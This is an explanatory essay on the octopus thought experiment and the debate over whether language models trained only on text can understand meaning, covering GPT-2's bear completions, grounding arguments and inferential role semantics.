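# Does a language model that can describe weapons against a bear, having only read text, understand what it says?

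## Where the bear example comes from and what it was meant to show

A language model is a computer system that learns to predict what comes next in a passage of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. By the end of the 2010s, such models performed well enough on language tasks that some researchers began to say they understood language, and others objected. The bear example is one of the best-known examples in that dispute. It comes from the octopus test, a thought experiment that the linguists Emily Bender, of the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, of Saarland University, set out in 2020. In it, a woman chased by a bear asks for help over a telegraph line, and her message reaches an octopus that has learned English only by listening in on that line.

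In *Climbing towards NLU* (NLU stands for natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) objected to what they called overclaims in their field about what language models understand. The developers of BERT, a Google language model, had written of training "a model that understands sentence relationships", and a Google blog post credited BERT with understanding the intent behind people's searches. Bender and Koller argued that a system that learns only from form, the observable marks, bytes or sounds of language, has no way to learn meaning, because they define meaning as a link between form and something outside language. The paper won the Association for Computational Linguistics' Best Theme Paper award that year. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), researchers were already arguing over "meaning" and "understanding" as models approached human scores on standard tests, and the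 paper brought those arguments to a head.

### The octopus test

A and B, both fluent English speakers, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands. They message each other using telegraphs that earlier visitors left behind, connected by an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent deep-sea octopus, taps the cable. It cannot visit or see the islands, and it knows no English at the start, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. In time it can predict with great accuracy how B will reply to A. It also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts, and perhaps learns to treat them as more or less interchangeable. But O has never encountered any of the objects the castaways write about, so if it were shown a coconut and a mango, it could not tell which one "coconut" names.

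Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Bender and Koller treat this as a weak form of the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether someone exchanging written messages with it can tell it from a human. Their version is weak because A has no reason to suspect that B has been replaced.

At first, O successfully poses as B. Most of the messages between A and B are small talk, meant to keep each other company, and a reply only has to be coherent as text. O has seen many such messages and can produce new sentences like the ones B used to write.

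A's next message is harder to answer. She has invented a coconut catapult, and she sends detailed instructions for building one and asks what B thinks of it and how to improve it. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" stand for, so it could not build the catapult even if it had the materials. But it can look for earlier messages with similar wording. B often answered "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so O sends that. A may well accept it. In Bender and Koller's account, she does so because she is an active listener. People who produce English sentences normally want to communicate something, so she assumes her correspondent does too and supplies the meaning herself.

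Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs a couple of sticks and frantically asks B how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller write that O fails here because the task requires mapping words accurately to real things, as well as reasoning and creative thinking. They add that A would now see through the deception if the bear had not eaten her first.

A is asking how to defend herself and has no time to prepare, so a useful reply must describe something a frightened person can do at once with what is in her hands. Directions for digging a pit trap, which might be sound advice for a hunter, would be useless to her.

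The messages differ in how much a reply must fit the facts on the islands and not just the conversation. Praise for a catapult is safe whatever the catapult looks like, but advice about a bear can be wrong in a way that A will discover. That is why the bear became the part people remember. Bender and Koller say the story tests both the learning of meaning and the reasoning needed to give answers that help in the real world, so they follow it with two narrower thought experiments. An octopus that knew what bears and sticks were but reasoned poorly would also fail A.

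O differs from an actual language model in two ways, one favoring the model and the other favoring O. O overhears only two people, while GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, learned from about 40 gigabytes of text gathered from 45 million web links posted on Reddit, according to *A Girl Has A Name* (2020), a paper on detecting disguised authorship. But O is an animal living in the sea, so it can observe its surroundings, which a model with only text cannot do. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a short paper on teaching the debate to undergraduates, has students consider what O could conclude if the messages differed between day and night, or how it might use the tides to identify words about tides. Bender and Koller intend neither difference to matter. They let O listen for as long as it likes, because they consider the amount of form beside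 the point, and they stipulate that O learns from the messages alone.

### GPT-2 in the octopus's place

In December 2019, Bender and Koller typed A's plea into a public demonstration of GPT-2, which continued it with "You're not going to get away with this!" For their conference talk, they drew the octopus sending A this reply and another that GPT-2 had produced, "The bear is chasing me!" Both replies appear in the University of Washington's *Neural language models*, a set of course slides that includes the talk.

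An appendix to the paper describes a somewhat fairer trial. GPT-2 had no training in answering questions, but its developers had claimed that it could do other tasks if the prompt looked like text in which the task would naturally occur. So Bender and Koller wrote the opening of a scene in which a man called Robinson cries out that a bear is chasing him and that he has only sticks, and asks what to do. A survivalist starts to reply, "Here's what you can do." They gave this to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about half the size of the largest, and printed the first five random completions.

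None of the five replies would have saved anyone from a bear. In one, the survivalist says, "Take one stick and punch the bear, and then run faster to the store", then advises Robinson to wait until the bear has gone, give her all of the sticks, and go back inside for his gun. Another begins, "You can strap the sticks to your chest and run away." A third tells him to place the sticks over his head, and says his heart will then stop and he will feel no fear. A fourth breaks off after a hashtag and becomes a local news report about a three-foot grizzly. The last sends Robinson back to civilisation to get his gun. Bender and Koller also tried other characters, including Crocodile Dundee, who advised hugging the bear and dying, but Robinson and the survivalist produced the best results.

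They thought GPT-2 had learned which activity words tend to appear with bears and sticks, such as strapping, placing, killing and fetching a gun. They thought its completions were useless because it did not know what the prompt or its own sentences meant, and so could not ground them in reality, that is, connect them to things outside language.

The first part is easy to see in the completions. The second is a guess at the cause, based on five samples from one model, and those samples suggest a different fault at least as strongly. Robinson has just said that sticks are all he has, yet two of the five replies tell him to get a gun. A reader can spot this contradiction by keeping track of what the text has already stated, without knowing anything about guns or bears. GPT-2 failed at something more basic than linking words to the world, so its failure could not show whether a model that did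 keep track would also fail.

A second appendix tested GPT-2 on arithmetic. Asked to complete "Three plus five equals", GPT-2 produced seven, six, ten and five, and in one case no number. Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model. Later work cited by Guerzhoy contradicted that forecast, as small models learned to add from examples written as text. He thinks Bender and Koller overlooked that a learner with the right built-in preferences can find a model of the data that corresponds to the world the data describe. The arithmetic case matters for the bear example because in both, Bender and Koller took the failure of one 2019 model as a sign of what a model can never learn from text alone.

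### How a language model learns

Whether a good answer about the bear counts against Bender and Koller depends on what the system learned from. Current systems learn in several stages, and the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence.

Developers first collect text, mostly from the web, and clean it: they strip out menus and other clutter, remove duplicates, and filter some of what is harmful or private. What remains can run to trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Then comes pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. Formally, it adjusts the model's parameters Θ so as to make this sum as large as possible:

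L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

U is the text, uᵢ is the token at position i, and k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use. If a passage reads "she sharpened the stick into a spear" and the model gives "spear" a probability of 0.02, the term for that token is log 0.02, or about −3.9. If a small change to the parameters raises the probability to 0.4, the term rises to about −0.9. Training consists of an enormous number of such changes. The sum involves only the token "spear" and the tokens before it, not actual spears, which is what Bender and Koller mean when they say that the task uses form alone. The formula doesn't specify what the parameters must encode for the sum to become large.

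Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. GPT-2 was a base model, and this explains some of its oddities. On the web, a scene about a bear could well be followed by a news item about a bear, even if the news item doesn't answer anything. To make a system that answers, developers train the base model further on a smaller set of instructions with suitable responses. They usually then add training on feedback. In the common version, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, developers also reward correct answers directly.

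Most current commercial systems learn from images as well as text, and some also learn from sound. Van Duijn and colleagues note that people still call them language models.

A modern chatbot is a poor test of Bender and Koller's claim, which concerns systems that learn only by predicting strings of text. They say that photographs paired with text could supply some of what is missing. They also mention dialogues annotated for whether the communication succeeded, as a source of information about the proper use of words. Human preference ratings look much like those annotations. So if a chatbot has seen millions of pictures of bears and people have graded its answers, its good advice about a bear does not yet challenge their thesis. To do that, the advice would have to come from a text-only model, trained without images, sound, sensors or bodily action, and preferably without much human grading.

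### From a good answer to understanding

Later models do answer the bear request sensibly, and this turned the example round: what began as an illustration of missing understanding became, for many readers, evidence that understanding was there after all. Written out in steps, their inference goes roughly like this:

1. To work out how someone with a few sticks can defend herself against a bear, one must understand words such as "bear", "stick" and "weapon".
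2. Some language models give advice on this that would work.
3. They work the advice out, and do not just repeat or recombine sentences from their training text.
4. What they know about bears and sticks they learned from text.
5. Therefore a system can come to understand such words from text alone.

Several steps in the inference are weak. Readers usually judge whether the advice would work just by reading it, much as A judged the praise for her catapult, so Bender and Koller's warning about generous listeners applies to them too. The answer alone doesn't show that the model worked the advice out, since people have written a good deal about bears and the model could be repeating them. The inference also assumes that the model's knowledge came only from text, which is true of some systems but false of many that people use.

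Bender and Koller expected O, a learner that has only form, to fail because they assumed that giving good advice about bears requires meaning and that form cannot supply meaning. If such a learner succeeds, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the success does not show which. Critics share the first assumption and reject the second. Someone who is sure that form cannot supply meaning will instead reject the first and conclude that giving good advice about bears never required understanding.

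Bender and Koller's paper hints at how they would respond if a model answered the bear request well. In 2020 other researchers were building translation systems that learned from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller granted that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that the lesson might be that accurate translation does not require understanding. That answer is consistent, but anyone who also gives it about the bear request can no longer treat the request as a test of understanding. If a good answer would not count as evidence of understanding, it is hard to see why GPT-2's bad answers should have counted as evidence against it.

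### Four things that "understanding" may mean

Much of the disagreement persists because people use the word "understanding" for different things. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the field as deeply divided, and cite a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-technology researchers who responded agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. They also report that Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who reviewed the debate in 2023, suggested the question may have no single answer because there are different kinds of understanding. We need to distinguish four kinds to discuss the bear example.

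Someone who says a system understands may mean only that it gives answers that work across a wide range of requests, including ones unlike its training text. In this sense, GPT-2 did not understand A's plea, and some later models do. Some philosophers think understanding is nothing more than using words correctly in this way. For everyone else, the pressing question is whether recall or surface statistics (regularities in which words occur together) could produce the same answers.

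A more demanding sense of understanding requires a world model, which is an internal representation whose parts and relations match those of the situation described, and which the system uses to produce its answers. In the bear case, something in the system would have to represent the woman, the animal, the distance between them and the length of the stick, and changing one of these would have to change the advice accordingly. A good answer suggests that such a representation exists, but researchers can also look for it directly by examining the model's internal activity. Whether training on text builds world models is therefore largely an empirical question.

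Reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for, as between "bear" and bears, is the sense closest to Bender and Koller's own. On their definition, even a good world model is not enough for reference. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), a paper on how researchers report the failures of language systems, explains that a translation system could have a rich, structured internal model of the world and use it to interpret every sentence, yet still operate without meaning if it had built that model from language alone. Readers who learn that text-only models "have no meaning" may well think this rules out such an inner model, but it does not. Two later questions about reference are whether a model's words can refer to bears because the people who wrote its training text were referring to bears, and whether the link from words to things can be worked out from the text itself.

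Finally, understanding what a bear is may seem to require experience of one, or at least of animals, weight, speed and fear. The question is whether one can understand a physical object without ever perceiving anything like it. Most people who could advise A well have never fought a bear, so the relevant experience cannot be of that exact situation. But they have all held a stick, and no text-only model has. Perception is also separate from consciousness, which philosophers commonly describe by saying that there is something it is like to be the creature. A robot with a camera and an arm could find out how far a stick reaches and how easily it snaps, but that would not settle whether it felt anything while doing so.

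## The view that text alone cannot give a system meaning

Bender and Koller use the octopus to illustrate their argument against text-only models, but the argument itself starts from a definition of meaning and does not depend on the story. Bender had been making the argument on Twitter for some time. She told Quanta Magazine that a "never-ending supply of people" kept insisting to her that language models understand. Koller suggested writing a peer-reviewed version to put an end to this, but Bender said it did not.

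### Meaning as a relation

People talk for a purpose, and Bender and Koller use the term communicative intent for what a speaker wants to get across. An intent is about something outside language. That may be a real window that the speaker wants someone to open, but it may also be a bank account or a situation she has made up. They then define meaning as a relation between expressions and intents:

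M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and E × I is the set of all possible pairs (e, i). M contains only the pairs in which people can use e to evoke i. On this definition, understanding means recovering i from e.

Listeners do this in two stages, because the same words can serve many purposes. What stays constant across all the uses of an expression is its standing meaning, and a second relation captures that:

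C ⊆ E × S

S is the set of standing meanings, and each language has its own C. Linguists disagree about what standing meanings are. Bender and Koller don't choose a theory and require only that a standing meaning have an interpretation, such as a way of testing whether a sentence is true of a given situation. The listener uses her knowledge of the language to get from the expression to its standing meaning, then uses what she knows about the situation and the speaker to infer the intent. In an example Bender and Koller take from the psychologist Herbert Clark, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", and the listener has to work out that he wants a pose with one hand inside the coat.

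Suppose the woman on the island sends the message "All I have is these sticks." Its standing meaning is roughly that the sender has some sticks at hand and nothing else, which anyone who could see her could check. Her intent is to get a plan for defending herself with them. If a castaway with a dying fire sent the same sentence, it would have the same standing meaning, but the intent might be to apologize for poor fuel. In both messages, the word "sticks" refers to particular objects on the beach.

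A text-only model gets the word and none of the rest. Its training text contains "stick" a great many times, near "throw", "dog", "carve" and "hockey", and from this it can learn that "stick" behaves much like "branch". But everything in the text belongs to E. Nothing in it is a stick, or a check on whether a sentence about sticks is true, or the wish of a person who needs one. It is as if the model were learning a two-column table from the left column alone. The argument then runs:

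1. Meaning, whether M or C, pairs expressions with something outside language.
2. No learner can acquire such a pairing from data that contain only the expressions.
3. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.
5. A system that has not learned meaning will fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it cannot connect what it produces to the world.

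Bender and Koller present the conclusion in step 4 as holding a priori, before anyone looks at how a particular model performs. Step 5, by contrast, is a prediction about behavior, and the bear request illustrates it.

### A program to run and a photograph to describe

Bender and Koller added two narrower thought experiments to the octopus test, both of which require much less reasoning and invention than the bear request.

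In one example, developers train a language model on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing website GitHub. The model gets only the code, without a compiler, a machine-level translation of the code, or sample inputs and outputs. Then someone gives it a program and asks what the program will output. The meaning of a Java program is easy to state because it is the function that turns the program's inputs into outputs. That function is the intent i, and the relation to learn is the set of pairs of programs and their functions.

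In the other example, the model learns from English text and a very large collection of photographs, but nothing connects the photographs to the text. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs in it are jumping, or asks, "Kim saw this picture and said 'What a cute dog!' What is cute?" The right answer to the second question would be a region of the photograph.

Bender and Koller call these tests ridiculous and patently unfair, and say the unfairness illustrates their argument. A person who knows Java can work out what a program does, and a person who knows English can point to the dog. The model can do neither because its training data left out what the tests cover.

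The Java case is weaker than it looks because real collections of code contain unit tests, which are short checks that programmers write to make sure their code works. For example, `assertEquals(square(4), 16)` records that the function `square`, given 4, should return 16. The text therefore does contain the inputs and outputs that were supposed to be missing. Bender and Koller considered this objection and accepted that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java this way, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret unit tests, which in their view would give it partial grounding in addition to form.

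Julian Michael disputed this in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), an essay he wrote as a doctoral student at Bender's university. He argued that nobody has to teach the model what a unit test is, because the best way to predict what comes after `assertEquals(square(4),` is to work out what `square` does to 4. Programs also contain less obvious clues. For example, they nearly always look up a list item by a number within the list's length, and a learner might use many such regularities to reconstruct how the arithmetic works. Michael also cautioned that programmers choose which cases to test, and if their choices are lopsided, the model may be unable to tell their habits from the rules of Java. Later experiments could examine what models in fact learn from programs.

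The unit tests help because text can contain both a program's inputs and its outputs, but it cannot contain a physical object such as a stick. Michael's objection is therefore strong against the Java case but leaves the photograph case mostly unaffected. It also shows that Bender and Koller should not have grouped arithmetic with the bear example, since text can contain the full answer to "Three plus five equals".

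### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

The idea that a system can handle symbols without understanding them is much older than language models. The American philosopher John Searle made this case in 1980 in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, a paper that Johann-Mattis List, a linguist at the University of Passau, says "reads like a current debate". Searle imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass him a story in Chinese and questions about it, and a rulebook in English tells him which symbols to hand back in response to which shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer does the same thing, so running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

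The best known of the objections Searle discusses is the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Many philosophers have found this answer too hasty. It relies on what the man would notice about himself, and a man who carried out billions of memorized steps might have no idea what they accomplished together.

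The octopus test and the Chinese room treat a good answer about the bear differently, though people often describe the first as an updated version of the second. Searle assumes that the answers are perfect, so a model that gave faultless advice would be the case he imagined and would not weaken his argument. Bender and Koller say that a learner with access only to form will not get that far, so faultless advice would count against their argument. Their argument, as Michael points out, is about what a system can learn from a certain kind of data, while Searle's is about a running program, however it came to be.

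Searle also differs from Bender and Koller about the remedy. Some of his critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answered that the camera would only supply more symbols for the man in the room to shuffle. Bender and Koller are open to such a remedy, since they object to what is missing from the training data.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which asks how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, and not just to the people who read its output. Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. An adult who already speaks another language might manage it, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts. Someone with no first language could not, because every definition would lead only to more unknown symbols. The same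 problem arises in English. If a dictionary defines a stick as a thin piece of wood from a tree, wood as the hard material of trees, and a tree as a tall plant with a trunk of wood, a reader who knows none of these words cannot learn them from the definitions, because "wood" and "tree" are each defined using the other.

Harnad's proposed solution is that a system first needs a basic stock of words that it can apply by itself, using its senses to pick out the things they name. It can then learn further words from descriptions. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes, and who reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can identify the first zebra she sees. Bender and Koller cite Harnad for the claim that learning from the dictionary alone is impossible, but his solution also implies that most of a vocabulary could come from text once a small part of it had been learned another way.

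### More text, inner representations and use

Bender and Koller discussed their thesis with colleagues for about 18 months before publishing it, and their paper answers the objections that kept coming up.

One objection is that the web holds so much text that a system must be able to learn meaning from it. The octopus could already listen for as long as it liked, so Bender and Koller consider a harder version, in which enough text might let it give sensible-looking replies forever without having learned meaning. They argue that it would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people keep wanting to say new things about a changing world. This assumes that a learner either grasps meaning or stores a list. A child who learns to carry the one can add numbers nobody has added before, without memorizing infinitely many sums. A model could likewise learn general procedures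 from text, and the question at issue is whether those procedures amount to meaning.

Others object that a model contains more than words, since its internal activity captures, for example, which words are similar in meaning. Bender and Koller grant this but call similarity a weak reflection of meaning. They say internal representations are not standing meanings, because they have no interpretation that ties them to a situation in which they would be true or false. They also argue that the representations are not communicative intents, because they are not enough to build a coconut catapult correctly. The first reason follows from the definition and would apply to any representation learned from text, however detailed. The second is about what the representations of 2020 could do, and a better model could overturn it.

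Bender and Koller respond to the high scores that models had reached on comprehension tests by citing two studies from 2019 in which BERT had exploited flaws in the tests. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the questions so that telltale words no longer gave away the answer. In the other test, the task was to say whether one sentence follows from another. BERT had relied on how many words the two sentences shared, and it did worse than chance on examples designed to defeat that shortcut. These results are good reasons to distrust a high score, but they are poor evidence about learning from form alone, because BERT had received further training on labeled examples for these tests, and Bender and Koller themselves say that such examples contain more than form.

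Bender and Koller also address the slogan "meaning is use", which people often attribute to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. They answer that "use" here refers to what people do with a word when they try to communicate, not to where the word appears in a collection of texts. A text records the words of such an exchange, but not whether the listener fetched the right stick. On this reading, the slogan does not imply that a model which has learned how "stick" appears in billions of sentences has learned what "stick" means.

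Lastly, some people believe that children learn language just by listening, in which case a machine might too. Bender and Koller reply with research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learning English picked up the sound distinctions of Mandarin from short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. Toddlers between 18 and 20 months old learned a new word from someone who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from a voice behind a screen. These studies show how much young children depend on other people, but they are weaker evidence about a language model, which learns quite differently and reads more text than anyone could in many lifetimes. If the findings did carry over to machines, they would also imply that adding photographs to a model's training would do little good, since television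 already pairs speech with pictures. Bender and Koller would not want that conclusion.

### Where the argument stops

Bender and Koller's thesis is narrower than its popular versions. They state that their arguments do not apply to a language model that becomes part of a larger system and is trained further on, for example, reading comprehension. The data for such tasks specify how one piece of text relates to another. A typical example gives two sentences and a label such as "entailed", meaning that the second follows from the first. A sufficiently sophisticated model might learn some aspects of meaning from such data, or from captioned photographs, annotated dialogues, or records of where a listener was looking. The argument also does not apply to models trained on unit tests.

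It is hard to say where form ends on this account. The label "entailed" is a string of letters, but Bender and Koller think it may carry more than form because a person has declared what it stands for. Yet web text contains many strings that serve a similar purpose without a developer declaring what they mean, such as quizzes followed by their answers, sentences followed by translations, and long posts followed by "tl;dr" and a summary. Bender and Koller discuss "tl;dr" as a cue that a user can add to make a model summarize. They say that, depending on one's perspective, either the model has learned to find summaries without understanding the text or the cue has provided a signal beyond pure form. If ordinary web text already contains such signals, few language models have learned strictly from form alone, and the thesis applies to few of them. If it does not, it is unclear why the same strings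 should carry more than form once a developer has put them in a data set.

### Definition or evidence

Michael's essay is the most careful attempt to determine whether Bender and Koller's conclusion is a discovery about language models or follows from their definition of meaning. He later described the essay to Quanta Magazine as a "takedown", though Bender had read a draft and corrected some of his misunderstandings, and the essay ends by defending a good part of her position.

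Step 2 of the argument holds that no learner can acquire a relation from data that contain only one side of it. Michael objects that statistical methods routinely recover things that were not observed. His example is the hidden Markov model, which explains a series of observations by a series of unseen states. Someone who had only a shop's daily umbrella sales could use it to infer that days come in two kinds, that each kind tends to last for a while, and how often one kind changes to the other. They could not tell from the sales that one kind is rainy, but they could learn that by looking out of the window once, and they would already have inferred the rest. Michael admits that this is an easy case, because whoever uses the method has assumed in advance what sort of hidden structure to look for.

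Michael applies the idea to color. Suppose the octopus has worked out from the castaways' messages where every color word lies on three scales: light to dark, warm to cool, and strong to washed out. It has never seen a color, so it does not know what the ends of the scales look like. One day it comes ashore, and A shows it an example of each end of each scale. It can now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael says it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land."

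Bender conceded something close to this during the online discussion at the 2020 conference. She wrote that language has so much structure that once a learner gets a toehold somewhere, it can "combine the toe hold + the structure to get a long ways." Michael notes that this may not mean the learner would understand much. Still, the concession changes the thesis. If a small toehold and a great deal of text can yield most of what people mean by their words, then text teaches much of meaning, though it cannot provide the toehold. Research, rather than a definition, would have to establish how large the toehold must be.

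Step 5, the prediction that a text-only system will eventually reveal its lack of understanding, could be wrong, but it is almost impossible to refute because it has no deadline. A model that passes a thousand tests may still fail the next one. In the same discussion, Koller phrased the prediction as the claim that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" such a learner. By 2020 the blogger Gwern Branwen had already coaxed reasonable-sounding advice about the bear out of GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, but Michael did not think this affected the thesis. He read the bear as an illustration of what the octopus lacks, and thought it was a mistake to treat it as a diagnostic test. But he asked readers who dismiss GPT-3's successes to be just as skeptical about GPT-2's failures.

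The habit of discounting a test once a machine has passed it predates the octopus thought experiment. Michael recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, designed to require common sense. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She replied that the challenge would not be "the test we thought it was". She turned out to be right, since researchers found flaws that made the questions easier than intended. But someone who gives this answer every time a machine passes a test is no longer treating test results as evidence.

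By definition, a text-only model never encounters a stick or any other thing its words stand for. It does not follow that the model can learn nothing about what "stick" means, and the lavender example gives a good reason to doubt that conclusion. The claim that the model will fail in conversation is a prediction, and Bender and Koller's evidence for it was a few samples from GPT-2 and some studies of BERT.

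The point Michael thinks worth keeping is about how a system gets its answers. To understand, the octopus must produce the right reply for reasons that will still hold when circumstances change, for instance when bear attacks, previously unheard of on the islands, become common. Matching B's replies would not be enough. He doubts that the octopus could learn by listening alone which regularities in the messages have a cause behind them, since finding causes usually requires the learner to intervene and see what happens.

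### Stochastic parrots, and the position in 2026

The argument's best-known slogan came a year after the octopus thought experiment. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about the problems of ever larger language models, including energy use, expense, and training text so vast that nobody knows what is in it. It also compares a language model to a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance), a system that strings together pieces of language according to how probable the combinations are, without reference to what they mean.

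Newspapers tend to explain the phrase as a claim about repetition. El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) says it means that a chatbot has learned to repeat whatever is most likely in a conversation. But the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment composes new sentences, and they still deny that it understands them. Showing that a model can write something new therefore refutes the newspaper version but does not refute the original argument. Salvaggio (2026) calls the comparison increasingly contested and reports that both Bender and Mitchell published updates on it in 2026.

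Neither Bender nor Koller has publicly given up the 2020 conclusion. In a public debate described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, Bender argued that language models do not really understand. She says in an El País interview, *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), that the models only manipulate form. There and to El Español, she repeats the 2020 warning that people imagine a mind behind the text when there is none. That habit explains why a reader would see understanding in a model's advice even if there were none. It does not show that there is none, since people have the same habit when they read one another's writing.

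Bender's emphasis has moved toward Searle's. The 2020 paper predicted that a text-only system would fail a sensitive enough test. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) says that even "the most flawless execution" of a task does not make a system intelligent. The two claims are compatible, because the 2020 paper had set aside the question of intelligence. But on the later view, a good answer about the bear would not help settle that question.

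Koller sounds more impressed by the technology. His lecture abstract, *LLMs for language and reasoning* (Koller, 2026), states that models seem to encode unprecedented amounts of knowledge about the world, though this knowledge is faulty and inconsistent. His group's page at Saarland University lists projects on planning, reasoning and world models. He nonetheless promised to argue that the way these models are trained "cannot, in principle, lead to human-level language understanding." This claim leaves room for understanding below the human level, whereas the earlier statement that such systems cannot learn meaning did not. He may not have softened his position, however, since the 2020 paper also gave "human-analogous" understanding as the field's goal.

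Bender and Koller both now speak about systems like ChatGPT, whose training goes well beyond predicting text. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes plain language models from chatbots trained on feedback, and the limits Bender and Koller set on their 2020 argument require the same distinction. Bender told El Español that companies have hired people to write dialogues and possible responses. By the terms of the 2020 paper, such data might teach a system some aspects of meaning, so the claim that today's chatbots understand nothing needs a separate argument.

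## The view that using words correctly is enough for understanding

A geography teacher can test whether a pupil understands the word "glacier" by asking her questions. If the pupil says that glaciers move slowly, grind rock and shrink in warmer climates, and also correctly answers questions she has never heard before, the teacher accepts that she understands the word. The pupil doesn't need to have visited a glacier, and the teacher doesn't examine her brain for a link between the word and the ice. People who think that language models understand want to apply the same standard to them. Suppose a model reliably says the right things about bears, sticks and spears, even in situations that no text describes, and changes its advice when the situation changes. On this view, anyone who still denies that the model understands these words must explain what is missing and how they would check that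 a person has it.

### A word's place among other words

Inferential role semantics, also known as conceptual role semantics, is a theory of meaning that suits this practice. On this theory, a word gets its meaning from its inferential role, which consists of the conclusions people can draw from sentences that contain it and the grounds on which they can assert those sentences. David Chalmers's *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* gives the simple example of a symbol AND, which means "and" if accepting P and accepting Q together lead a thinker to accept P AND Q, and accepting P AND Q leads her to accept each half. There is no object to point at, and it is hard to see what someone who reasons this way could fail to understand about the word.

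In *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997), Ned Block traces the view to Ludwig Wittgenstein and the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. He stresses that a thought's role includes the effects it would have had in other circumstances as well as its actual effects. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, to grasp a concept is to be prepared to make certain inferences.

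"Spear" has far more connections than AND. Here are ten inferences that a competent speaker might make. An expert on bears would dispute some of them, but they are enough to show how the theory works.

1. If something is a spear, it is a weapon.
2. If someone scrapes the end of a stick against rough stone for several minutes, she sharpens it.
3. If a stick is stiff and has a point, it will serve as a spear.
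4. If someone holds a spear by its blunt end, her reach grows by nearly the length of the spear.
5. If a bear is to strike someone, it must come within about a metre of her.
6. If a bear charges someone, it runs straight at her.
7. If a bear charges, it covers about 15 metres a second.
8. If someone runs from a charging bear, the bear catches her.
9. If an animal runs onto a point that cannot move back, its own weight drives the point in.
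10. If the blunt end of a spear rests against something solid, the point cannot move back.

Suppose A is standing with a cliff at her back when a bear charges from 45 metres away. She has two sticks. One is as tall as she is and has broken to a sharp point, and the other is blunt and no longer than her forearm. None of the ten inferences is about a cliff, a broken stick or a choice between two sticks.

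By (7), she has three seconds. By (2), sharpening the short stick would take minutes, and (8) rules out running. The long stick is stiff and has a point, so by (3) it is already a spear, no matter how it got its point, and by (1) it is the weapon she asked for. By (4) and (5), its point will reach the bear before the bear can strike her, and by (6), she knows where the bear will be. By (9) and (10), she should wedge the blunt end against the cliff and let the bear run onto the point. So the advice is: "Don't run, and don't stop to carve anything. Jam the long stick against the rock behind you and aim it at the bear's chest."

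The advice depends on the facts. If the long stick is rotten, (3) no longer applies and the plan fails. If the bear is 300 metres away and eating berries, (6) and (7) do not apply, and A has time to sharpen a stick or, better, to leave. These are the other circumstances that Block has in mind. GPT-2's advice that Robinson fetch his gun did not fit the facts, because he had only sticks.

The theory requires a system to move from such facts to such advice, and to stop doing so when a relevant fact changes. The system does not need to store a list like this one, and no language model does.

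Jerry Fodor and Ernie LePore (1998), critics of the theory, point out that its supporters disagree about which of these inferences make up a word's meaning. If all of them do, a child who has never heard how fast bears run means something different by "bear" than a ranger does, and perhaps no two people mean the same thing by any word. If only some do, supporters have to say which, and none has produced a list that the others accept. Supporters usually answer that understanding comes in degrees. This helps anyone defending language models, since a model that makes most of the inferences would then understand most of what people understand.

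### Whether meaning needs reference

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, of the AI company DeepMind, applied this theory to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that Bender and Koller assume, but do not demonstrate, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "justice", though it names no object, and "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine could exist. They also understand "aphid-sized accordion" the first time they hear it.

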